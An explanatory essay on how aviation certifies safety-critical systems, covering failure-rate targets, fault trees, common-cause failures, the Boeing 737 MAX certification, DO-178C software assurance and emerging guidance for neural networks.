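Regulators can often restrict where a fleet drives instead of approving or banning all of it. California's freeway ban keeps Waymo's cars off the roads where they drove into construction zones and leaves them on city streets, where their record is strongest. Such a restriction gives up only the benefits of the banned driving, but it is possible only when someone has noticed the fault and can describe the conditions that trigger it.

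## How does aviation reach a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours?

Britain's transport department rejected a numerical target for driverless cars, but aviation regulators have one. They allow each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to occur about once in a billion flight hours. No fleet is large enough to test this. By the zero-failure bound, it would take 3 billion flight hours without one, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components, which they can measure.

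### Where the billion comes from

The figure grew out of the British rules for Concorde in the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, still uses it, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains the reasoning. British officials estimated that there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that roughly 10% of these came from the design of aircraft systems. They decided that a new aircraft should do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft, which they found impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

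1 in 1 million × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour.

The European Union's regulator gives the same derivation, and EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* describes the hundred as an arbitrary assumption. Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour | Meaning in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | May happen to each aircraft in its lifetime |
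| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Unlikely for any one aircraft, but may happen several times across a fleet |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | May happen a few times to all aircraft of the type together |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Should never happen to any aircraft of the type |

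The target's verbal and numerical definitions match only roughly. A fleet of 4,800 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 432 million hours. A catastrophic failure condition exactly at its limit would have a 65% chance of never happening in that time. But if all hundred conditions were at their limits, the fleet would have about 43 crashes. The target is acceptable only if most catastrophic failure conditions are much rarer than the limit. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed using them and its other rules have been acceptably safe in service.

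One of those other rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A design breaks this rule if one valve's failure would bring down the aircraft, even if the valve fails only once in 10 billion hours. The only exception is a failure that any knowledgeable person would agree wouldn't happen, and the manufacturer may not use a probability to argue this.

### From components to a whole aircraft

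A fault tree is a diagram for calculating the rate of a rare failure from the rates of more common ones. Engineers start with the catastrophe and work back through its possible causes until they reach component failures with known rates. They add the probabilities of causes that would each be enough on their own, and multiply the probabilities of independent causes that have to occur together.

Suppose that an aircraft needs a flight-control computer with two channels, either of which can do the whole job. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

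1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

which is ten times better than the target.

The failure rate of one channel is much easier to measure than the rate at which both fail. A hundred aircraft with two channels each, flying 3,000 hours a year, collect 600,000 channel-hours annually. Six months without a failure would support the figure of 1 failure in 100,000 hours at 95% confidence. Directly measuring how often both channels fail together would take 30 billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped for a similar reduction in testing when they divided a car's sensing among three subsystems.

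The calculation assumes that both channels work at the start of the hour, but a backup can fail without anyone noticing. If mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed rises to 1 in 100 just before the test. The chance of losing both channels in the next hour is then 1 in 10 million, a thousand times higher than in the first calculation.

Regulators limit how long such a hidden failure can last. The FAA generally wants the chance that a backup has already failed to be no more than 1 in 1,000. In the FAA's example, if the backup is at that limit, the other component can fail no more than once in a million hours. If the other component fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that the backup has already failed must be below 1 in 10,000. For the computer in our example, this means testing the backup every 10 hours, which is more practical with a built-in monitor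 than with a mechanic.

The manufacturer presents these calculations in a system safety assessment, which the Federal Register (2024) defines as a structured process for identifying risks in the design of aircraft systems and showing that the systems meet safety requirements. The FAA accepts that data on component failures are imprecise, so a calculated rate of up to three times the target may still pass. But a calculated rate below the target is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

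### Faults that both channels share

The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several supposedly independent parts at once, such as the loss of a power supply that feeds both channels. If each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and 1% of those failures have a shared cause, both channels fail together about once in 10 million hours. That is a thousand times the rate calculated in the fault tree and a hundred times the permitted rate.

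| Share of channel failures with a common cause | Rate at which both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 million hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million hours |

Adding a third channel wouldn't help if it used the same power supply. All three channels would almost never fail independently at the same time, but a fault in the power supply would still disable them all once in 10 million hours.

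To meet the target, then, no more than about 1 channel failure in 10,000 can have a shared cause. As with a car's sensors, counting failures can't show this, because it would take about 30,000 channel failures with no shared cause among them, and observing that many would take about 3 billion channel-hours.

Engineers therefore have to argue from the design that the channels are independent, which is a form of assurance. The FAA guidance counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If such a set could destroy the aircraft, the design breaks the single-failure rule.

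Engineers look for shared causes of failure in three ways. They check each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, such as a pipe that might leak onto the wiring of both channels. They study outside events, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning, and trace everything each could damage at once. They also look for errors in specification, manufacturing or maintenance that could affect every copy of a component.

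For physical faults, engineers can often remove the shared cause by giving each channel its own power supply and running the wires along opposite sides of the aircraft. They can trace these connections on a drawing, which they can't do for the errors that two neural networks learn to share. Software is also difficult, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Aviation controls those mistakes through development rules and doesn't assign software a failure probability.

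### Engines over the ocean

Aviation does rely heavily on statistics for some functions. American rules used to require most twin-engine airliners to stay within an hour's flight of an airport, measured at their single-engine speed. Since 1985 the FAA has let aircraft fly farther from airports if their engines rarely shut down in flight.

Under Appendix K of the American design rules for airliners, a manufacturer that relies on service experience normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours from aircraft already flying with the same engine. The engine's average shutdown rate over the past 12 months must also be below a limit that depends on how far the aircraft may fly from an airport.

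| Longest flight to an airport on one engine | Permitted shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate | Chance per flight hour of losing both engines, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.05 | 12.5 | 1 in 100 million |
| 3 hours | 0.02 | 5 | 1 in 420 million |
| More than 3 hours (5.5 in this example) | 0.01 | 2.5 | 1 in 910 million |

The last column is a rough calculation. If r is the shutdown rate per hour and T is the hours to the airport, the chance that either engine stops in a given hour is 2r. The chance that the other engine stops on the way to the airport is rT, so the chance of both is 2r²T per hour. For r = 0.00002 and T = 3, this is 2.4 in a billion. The true figure would be lower because aircraft spend most of a long flight closer to an airport than the limit requires.

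Appendix K requires less evidence than the zero-failure bound would. An engine with five shutdowns in 250,000 hours has a measured rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, which meets the limit for 3-hour diversions, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be as high as 0.042. Regulators can accept this partly because they keep monitoring the rate after approval, and extra shutdowns would reveal an unreliable engine long before an aircraft was likely to lose both engines.

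Statistics work here because a single engine shutdown is usually harmless. The aircraft lands on its other engine, the airline reports the shutdown, and data build up quickly without anyone being hurt. Shutdowns serve as a surrogate for crashes, but estimating the crash rate from them again requires the engines to fail independently. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 leaked fuel over the Atlantic until both engines stopped, and the pilots glided to the Azores. A leak like this can stop both engines even if each is very reliable. American rules for these routes therefore also cover maintenance, and generally stop an airline from having the same mechanic do the same work on both engines during one visit.

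### Landing in fog

Many airliners can land themselves when fog hides the runway from the pilots. The FAA's 1999 guidance on such landings, Advisory Circular 120-28D, limited the chance of each of several bad landings to 1 in a million. These included touching down less than 200 feet or more than 2,700 feet past the start of the runway, and putting a wheel more than 70 feet from the centreline.

Showing this with the zero-failure bound would take 3 million landings without a bad one. Manufacturers instead simulate many landings, choosing the wind, the aircraft's weight and the errors in the radio beam at random from realistic ranges. They then make far fewer real landings to check the simulator.

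Engineers measure how far from the start of the runway the aircraft touches down in each simulated landing, so they learn something even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the landings average 1,400 feet with a standard deviation of 250 feet and follow a bell curve. The 200-foot limit is 4.8 standard deviations below the average, so the aircraft would land too short about once in 1.3 million attempts and too long about once in 10 million.

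Suppose the manufacturer then makes 100 real landings, which measure the standard deviation to within about 14%. If it were really 285 feet instead of 250, the aircraft would land too short about once in 80,000 attempts, far more often than the rule allows, so the test landings can't confirm the result by themselves. Engineers can check the simulator more closely by giving it the wind recorded on each test flight and seeing whether the simulated aircraft touches down where the real one did.

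A good match in ordinary landings doesn't confirm the extremes of the bell curve, and estimating crashes from near-misses has the same weakness. Extrapolation is safer for landings because the main causes of variation are physical and measurable, and a small change in the wind normally moves the touchdown point only a little. Unlike a driverless car, an autopilot also doesn't have to recognise unusual objects such as an overturned lorry.

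Engineers use fault trees to calculate the risk of equipment failures during landing separately. The FAA says to treat the weather a system is designed for as certain, so the manufacturer can't count on fog being rare. For a failure that matters only during landing, the FAA also applies the limit to each flight, so the manufacturer can't lower the calculated risk by averaging it over a long flight.

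### Aircraft on a collision course

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. The international standard, in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention, sets limits on collisions as a share of those that would happen without the system.

| The other aircraft | Highest permitted share of collisions that still happen |
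|---|---|
| Has no collision-avoidance system | 18% |
| Has one, but its pilots don't respond | 32% |
| Has one, and its pilots respond | 4% |

Showing that a system meets a limit of 4% takes far less evidence than showing that it meets one in a billion, because the test starts with two aircraft already in danger. To measure a share of 4% to within 20% of its value, engineers need about 96 collisions that the system fails to prevent, which takes about 2,400 encounters that would otherwise end in a collision. If 1 in 500 simulated encounters would end in a collision without the system, they need about 1.2 million simulations, which a computer can easily run.

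The simulated encounters have to resemble real ones. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for example, used recordings from American air-traffic radars to build a statistical model of how aircraft approach each other. The model generates new encounters with realistic speeds, turns and climbs, and engineers run each one with and without the collision-avoidance system. Radar records nearly all the behaviour relevant to this test, which is mostly where the two aircraft are and how they move. A recording of positions and movements in city traffic would capture much less of what a driverless car has to deal with.

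The results also depend on whether pilots follow the system's instructions. The permitted share of collisions is eight times higher when the other aircraft's pilots ignore theirs. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the system told one crew to climb while an air-traffic controller told them to descend. The crew followed the controller, the other aircraft descended as its own system instructed, and the collision killed 71 people.

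### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also relied on pilots to make a system safe, but its assumption about them was wrong. Two almost new 737 MAX airliners crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

The MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight the sensor was wrong and MCAS activated more than 20 times, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. The same source quotes the US transport department's Inspector General, who found that Boeing had not rated the risks of MCAS as catastrophic and had therefore let it rely on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

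The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". That rating allowed the failure once in 100,000 hours and let a single fault cause it. If Boeing had rated it as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have barred a design with one sensor, however reliable the sensor was.

MCAS had also changed during development, according to a timeline of the certification by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), summarised in Insurance Journal (2020). A 2012 briefing for the FAA mentioned MCAS in two lines of 482 slides, as a minor change that worked only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to a wide range of speeds and let it move the stabiliser more than four times as far. According to AIN (2020), Boeing did not send certification documents about this change to the FAA, and although the FAA's flight-test staff knew of it, key certification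 engineers told the Inspector General that they did not.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes further gaps in the analysis. Boeing studied single and multiple failures before it changed MCAS and did not repeat the study afterwards. It identified false data from one sensor as a possible failure but did not analyse that failure in the study. It also judged that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that none of this broke the rules, and a draft FAA review in early 2019 also found no breach.

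The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. FAA guidance allowed four seconds to recognise and respond to a runaway stabiliser, which is how an MCAS fault would appear to pilots. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded the event in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA.

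Fault trees don't handle assumptions about pilot behaviour well. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so if pilots can recognise a failure and correct it without too much work, the manufacturer may assume in the calculation that they always will.

In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated the risk if Boeing never fixed MCAS. Assuming that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly, it projected that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, with more than 2,900 deaths.

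If 15 crashes result from 1% of malfunctions, the FAA was expecting about 1,500 malfunctions. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, that is one malfunction in about 290,000 hours, well within the limit for a major failure. MCAS could meet the numerical target for its rating, even though the rating was wrong. There would be one crash in about 29 million hours, which is 35 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* gives another FAA figure from the same period, 2.68 deaths per million flight hours. At about 190 deaths per crash, that is 14 times the allowed rate.

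The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed its emergency instructions to airlines were sufficient. Boeing was due to fix MCAS by July 2019, and in the meantime it delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387.

On the FAA's figures, the risk of the decision looked small. Between the two crashes, an average of about 310 aircraft flew a total of roughly 340,000 hours. At a rate of one crash in 29 million hours, the chance of another in that time was about 1%. But the same figures imply about one more MCAS malfunction in that time, so the low estimate depended almost entirely on the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would cope. If only half could, the chance of a second crash would have been about 45%.

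The House committee thought that 1 in 100 was far too optimistic because of what had happened to Boeing's test pilot. According to The Columbian, an expert panel convened by the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method of estimating risk, but the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel.

The committee concluded that the rules were at fault, since an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice. Alternatively, Boeing and the FAA may have applied sound rules badly, because the single-failure rule would have prevented this design if the rating had been right. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise documenting failure modes and pilot response times, and the FAA did so by revising its guidance in 2024. Under that guidance, manufacturers should verify that pilots will notice a failure and can correct it in time, consider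 what happens if they don't, and change the task or the system if pilots can't be expected to manage.

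## Why does aviation give software no failure probability?

A fault tree needs a failure rate for every part that could contribute to a crash. Engineers can measure one for a pump or a sensor, but nobody can run a flight-control program long enough to measure a rate near one failure in a billion hours. Regulators therefore don't ask for a software failure rate. They require the manufacturer to develop the software under rules that are stricter the more harm a failure could do. Engineers have argued for more than thirty years about whether this is good enough.

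### How long a test would take

The best-known calculation is in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993). They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. On average, one test computer would take 1.14 million years to reach its first failure, ten would take 114,000 years, and 10,000 would take 114 years. These computers have built-in backups and are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

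Even these times are too short for a firm conclusion, because one failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. By the zero-failure bound, one computer would have to run for 3.4 million years without a failure to support the claim at 95% confidence. With no prior belief about the failure rate, the Bayesian formula from Littlewood and Strigini gives a system that has run for a billion hours without a failure only a 50% chance of running for another billion without one.

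Developers might hope to save time by extrapolating from how the failure rate fell as they repaired earlier bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of repair. On the fitted trend, each further repair cuts the failure rate by a factor of about four. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours, so it can be allowed to fail on only about 3 inputs in a million billion. The trend reaches that rate after 23 repairs.

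But testers have to find a bug before they can repair it. The 23rd bug would appear about once in 100 trillion inputs, which would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. These figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the six observed repairs.

Butler and Finelli did find an exception. The expected time to the first failure is

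(inputs per flight ÷ permitted chance of failure) × time to test one input.

A system that takes few inputs needs far fewer tests, and a tester can run them one after another instead of waiting for them to arrive. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the times are:

| Inputs the system takes in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
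| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Engineers can't slow down a flight-control system to take advantage of this, because the aircraft needs corrections many times a second. Slower systems also tend to do more computing for each input, so a tenth of a second per input is optimistic for them. Testers still have to check every answer.

The exception does fit a nuclear reactor's protection system, which acts only in an emergency. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how this worked at the British power station Sizewell B. The protection software was originally required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough because the station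 also had a simpler backup system without software. After regulators licensed the reactor, engineers ran many realistic test demands, and the results supported the revised figure with high confidence.

The designers had made the number testable by requiring less of the software. This is harder to do for flight controls on a modern airliner, because the software has to work continuously and the aircraft can't simply shut down in the air.

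### Why an expert's estimate doesn't help

An expert might still say that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, because careful people built it by proven methods. To use that number in a fault tree, engineers have to allow for the chance that the expert is wrong.

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a program fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000, and can't say any more than that. Bishop and colleagues asked what the least favourable reading of this belief would be. If the expert is right, the program fails on exactly 1 demand in 100,000, and if the expert is wrong, it fails every time. With x for the expert's doubt and y for the claimed rate, the chance of failure on the next demand is

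x + y − xy = 0.01 + 0.00001 − 0.0000001 ≈ 1 in 100.

The 1% of doubt makes the result a thousand times worse than the claim. By the same formula, nobody could justify a figure of one in a billion unless their doubt was also below one in a billion. A program that always fails would fail its first test, so some failure-free running makes the result much less severe. But reaching one in a billion this way brings back the problem of test time.

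Mechanical engineers often deal with uncertainty by making things stronger than necessary. A bridge designed for 40 tonnes will hold a 30-tonne lorry even if the steel is slightly worse than expected. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally has no such margin, because a small change in the input can produce a completely different result. A program that tracks 40 aircraft correctly may crash with 30 if one of them has an unusual character in its name.

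### Writing the program several times

Copies of one program share all its bugs, so they can't serve as independent backups. Some software engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would if their failures were independent. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

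Programs can fail together even if their authors never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that every program fails on 7% of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then fails on 0.07% of all inputs, as in the experiment. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 1 input in 2 million. With the hard inputs, they fail together on

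1% × 7% × 7% ≈ 1 input in 20,000,

which is a hundred times as often.

In this example, a majority vote among three programs fails about five times less often than a single program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail nearly 500 times less often. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites Les Hatton's analysis of real data from the Knight–Leveson experiment, which found that three versions with a vote were 5 to 9 times better than one. Separate versions therefore help, but multiplying their failure probabilities in a fault tree would greatly overstate how much.

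As with hardware channels, testing can't show that a particular set of versions is independent enough. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independent ones would. A 100-year test would probably contain no joint failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

Regulators still disagree about how much weight to give separately developed versions of the same software. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA did not want to rely on careful development alone to prevent a total loss of flight controls, and promoted dissimilar software as an extra defence. They argue that the research EASA relied on does not support its position. They prefer one very good version, but the aircraft then has no defence if that version has a fault everyone missed.

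The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made each one cheap. Cheaper versions don't solve the problem that Knight and Leveson found, especially if the same model writes all of them and tends to repeat its mistakes.

### One requirement, from text to test

RTCA, an American standards body, publishes the software guidance that the industry uses, now in an edition called DO-178C. The FAA accepts compliance with it as one way to get software approved. RTCA warns in the document that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The design assurance level, from A to E, depends on the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. Each level has a list of objectives, which are results that the developers have to achieve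 and document. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the number of objectives for Levels A to D:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in every decision, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
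| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements, with no target for the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Ground spoilers, the panels on top of the wing that open after touchdown to press the aircraft onto its wheels, are an example of how the process works. They would be very dangerous if they opened in flight, so the safety assessment might put their software at Level A. A simplified system requirement might be that the spoilers open only when both main landing legs carry weight.

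Software engineers write a more detailed requirement from this, such as the sensor reading that counts as carrying weight. A programmer then turns it into code:

if the left leg is loaded and the right leg is loaded, open the spoilers.

The developers keep a record that links the system requirement to the software requirement, the code and the tests. This traceability lets a reviewer start from any line of code and find the requirement that justifies it, or start from a requirement and find its code and tests.

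The testers write their tests from the requirement without relying on the code:

| Left leg | Right leg | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded | Loaded | Spoilers open |
| Loaded | Not loaded | Spoilers stay closed |
| Not loaded | Loaded | Spoilers stay closed |

At Level A the tests have to show that each condition can change the result by itself. The first two rows show this for the right leg, and the first and third show it for the left. A test with neither leg loaded isn't necessary. For ten conditions joined by "and", 11 tests are enough, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

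Measuring coverage also has less obvious benefits, according to Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). Suppose the programmer left in a switch that opens the spoilers for workshop checks. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test uses it, and the coverage measurement shows code that never ran. The developers then have to justify the switch or remove it. Testers also can't reach full coverage with vague requirements, so measuring it forces people to write detailed ones.

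For some objectives, a person other than the developer has to do the checking. Regulators can't read everything, so the FAA appoints engineers, many of whom work for the manufacturers, to oversee much of the process. Rushby notes the conflict of interest but adds that these engineers may know the system much better than an outsider would.

Software can pass all these checks and still contribute to an accident. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. According to Daniels and Tudor, one factor was that the spoilers and the engines' reverse thrust were delayed by a rule that required both landing legs to carry weight first. In the simplified version above, the second and third tests cover an aircraft landing on one leg, and the software passes them if it keeps the spoilers closed. More testing against the requirement would only have confirmed that the software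 worked as specified.

### Does the process make software reliable?

Rushby found no crash in passenger service that investigators had attributed to a software error. Eleven years later, Daniels and Tudor make the narrower claim that no airliner has been lost because software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C failed to meet its requirements. They list four accidents in which the software met an unsafe requirement: the A320 overruns at Warsaw and, in 2007, São Paulo, and the two 737 MAX crashes.

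As a rough illustration, suppose that airliners flew a billion hours over those three decades. With no crash from software that broke its requirements, the zero-failure bound is 3 per billion hours for all the software on board. Counting the four accidents that involved bad requirements, the average is 4 per billion hours. Both figures are far below the 1 per 10 million hours that British officials originally allowed for all of an aircraft's systems.

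This is good evidence that airline software as a whole has been safe. But it is an average over many aircraft types and software versions, so it doesn't show that any particular program meets its own limit. The 737 MAX barely affects the average, although two of them crashed within two years of the type entering service.

It is also hard to tell how much of the record is due to DO-178C. Rushby mentions that it may also be due to investigators finding the causes of accidents and changing the rules after each one, to aircraft designs changing slowly, and to a few experienced companies doing most of the work. He worried that this experience was being diluted as manufacturers sent software work to firms without a tradition of safety engineering. If these other factors matter more than DO-178C's objectives, a newcomer could meet every objective and still produce worse software.

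A company's own record gives only modest support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced n successful products out of n, and we knew nothing about it before, the chance that the next product succeeds is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten successes, the formula gives an 8% chance that the next program falls short. It also relies on the new program being similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

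Littlewood and Strigini had criticised the standard's approach for accepting an "insufficient method of certification" because no sufficient one existed. Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found little hard evidence that the recommended practices make software more reliable. Nobody was collecting basic facts such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

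Daniels and Tudor think it is a mistake to look for a failure rate at all. The usual formula assumes that a program has the same chance of failing every time it runs, but a program with a counter that overflows at 65,536 will work 65,535 times and then fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and stop working the next day. Daniels and Tudor would rather put the effort into better requirements and into formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what its specification says.

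Their examples show that a clean test record can mislead. Both programs had a real chance of failing in use, and the tests missed it because they didn't cover the full range of conditions. But someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for passengers to fly, and that requires some estimate of the risk. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the natural way to express that decision, and that even a choice between two ways of building software depends on which one makes accidents rarer.

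### The chance that a program has no faults

Rushby calls it a conundrum that the rules set lower failure rates for more dangerous failures, while the objectives only require more evidence that the software is correct. One answer develops the "perfectionist" idea that Bertolino and Strigini described. All the reviews and tests may give an assessor some confidence that the program has no dangerous faults at all. The chance of a failure is then

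chance that the program has a fault × chance that it fails if it has one.

Nuclear engineers assume that the first number is 1 and use testing to estimate the second. Aviation regulators in effect assume that the second is 1, so everything depends on the development process. Rushby used the formula to estimate what that process achieves. Software had been involved in several incidents, which, given the total operating hours, suggested a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million hours, or worse. One was probably the 2005 incident in which, according to New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*, a software error made a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 manoeuvre on its own after the system accepted data from a failed sensor. If a faulty program has no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing after extensive testing of whole aircraft, the chance that Level A software has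 a dangerous fault is about 1 in 10,000. This is Rushby's rough guess, but it is 100,000 times higher than the one in a billion that a literal reading of the target would suggest.

Freedom from faults is especially valuable over a long service life. If p is the chance that the program is fault-free, and q is the chance that a faulty one fails on a given flight, the chance of getting through n flights without a failure is

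p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

However many flights there are, this never falls below p. The table compares two programs with q at 1 in 100,000.

| Flights | Program that certainly has a fault | Program that is 99% likely to be fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 100 million | 0% | 99% |

By 2014 the A320 family had made over 62 million flights, so the last row is a realistic length of service. A program that certainly has a fault would have to fail less than once in about 10 billion flights to have a 99% chance of completing that service without failing.

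Regulators also want some protection in case the program does have a fault. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators don't need to be confident about the whole service life at the start. Test flights only have to justify the first six months with a small fleet, and those six months then help to justify the next six with a larger one. If each stage doubles the total number of flights, p is 99% and there have been no failures so far, the chance of a failure in the next stage is at most about 0.25%, whatever the value of q. This is because a program that fails often would probably have failed already, while one that fails rarely will probably get through the next stage too. Starting from 1,000 test flights, 17 doublings take the total past 100 million flights. Waymo's expansion in stages uses similar reasoning, except that its cars are certain to have some crashes.

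The argument depends on where the 99% comes from. To estimate it, Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that had met the objectives would ever fail, or counting how many such programs have failed in service. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer with no other evidence would need 98 similar programs without a fault to justify 99%. Even then, an aircraft with 100 critical programs would have a 63% chance of carrying at least one with a fault. Rushby and colleagues offered the argument as a theory that researchers still had to test against real data and with aircraft certifiers.

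The idea is easier to apply to a small program that watches a large one. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex main channel and a backup so simple that it may well be perfect. If the main channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in a million. The two numbers can be multiplied without assuming that the channels fail independently, because a perfect backup works on every input and the calculation assumes that an imperfect one always fails when the main channel does.

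Engineers may still have misunderstood the requirements for both channels in the same way, so the total failure probability has to include the chance of a shared mistake. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example in which that chance is 1 in 100,000. The total is then 1.1 in 100,000, almost all of it from the shared mistake.

### Software that learns from data

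DO-178C assumes that people write the requirements and that every line of code exists to meet one of them. This doesn't work for a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. Its developers can write the requirement "find the runway", but the network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and nobody can identify which of them make it recognise a wet runway at dusk.

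Test coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks, because the code that runs them mainly multiplies and adds, with very few decisions. A few images can exercise every line, and a network that mistakes a motorway for a runway would have the same coverage as one that doesn't.

Regulators are working on a replacement. EASA's 2023 roadmap for artificial intelligence sorts systems into those that assist people, those that work in a team with people and those that act by themselves. Its 2024 guidance covers the first two kinds and asks for "learning assurance", which requires developers to define the conditions in which the network will work and show that their data represent those conditions and that the network performs well on data it did not train on. EASA published its first proposed rules on the subject for consultation in November 2025.

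The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The agency plans to start with uses where a failure would do little harm and to extend the rules as it gains experience. SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 or ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. Its first edition is meant for networks that finish training before they enter service.

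Checking performance on new data is a form of statistical testing. If a network finds the runway in all 3,000 images from separate landings, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. This may be enough for a system that only advises the pilot, but it falls far short of the evidence needed for one whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

Mathematical proof can do better for some small networks. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, chooses its advice from a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of proving statements about such networks for every input in a given range, such as that a network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching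 from the left. The paper proved several such statements, and for another it found an input on which a network gave the wrong advice.

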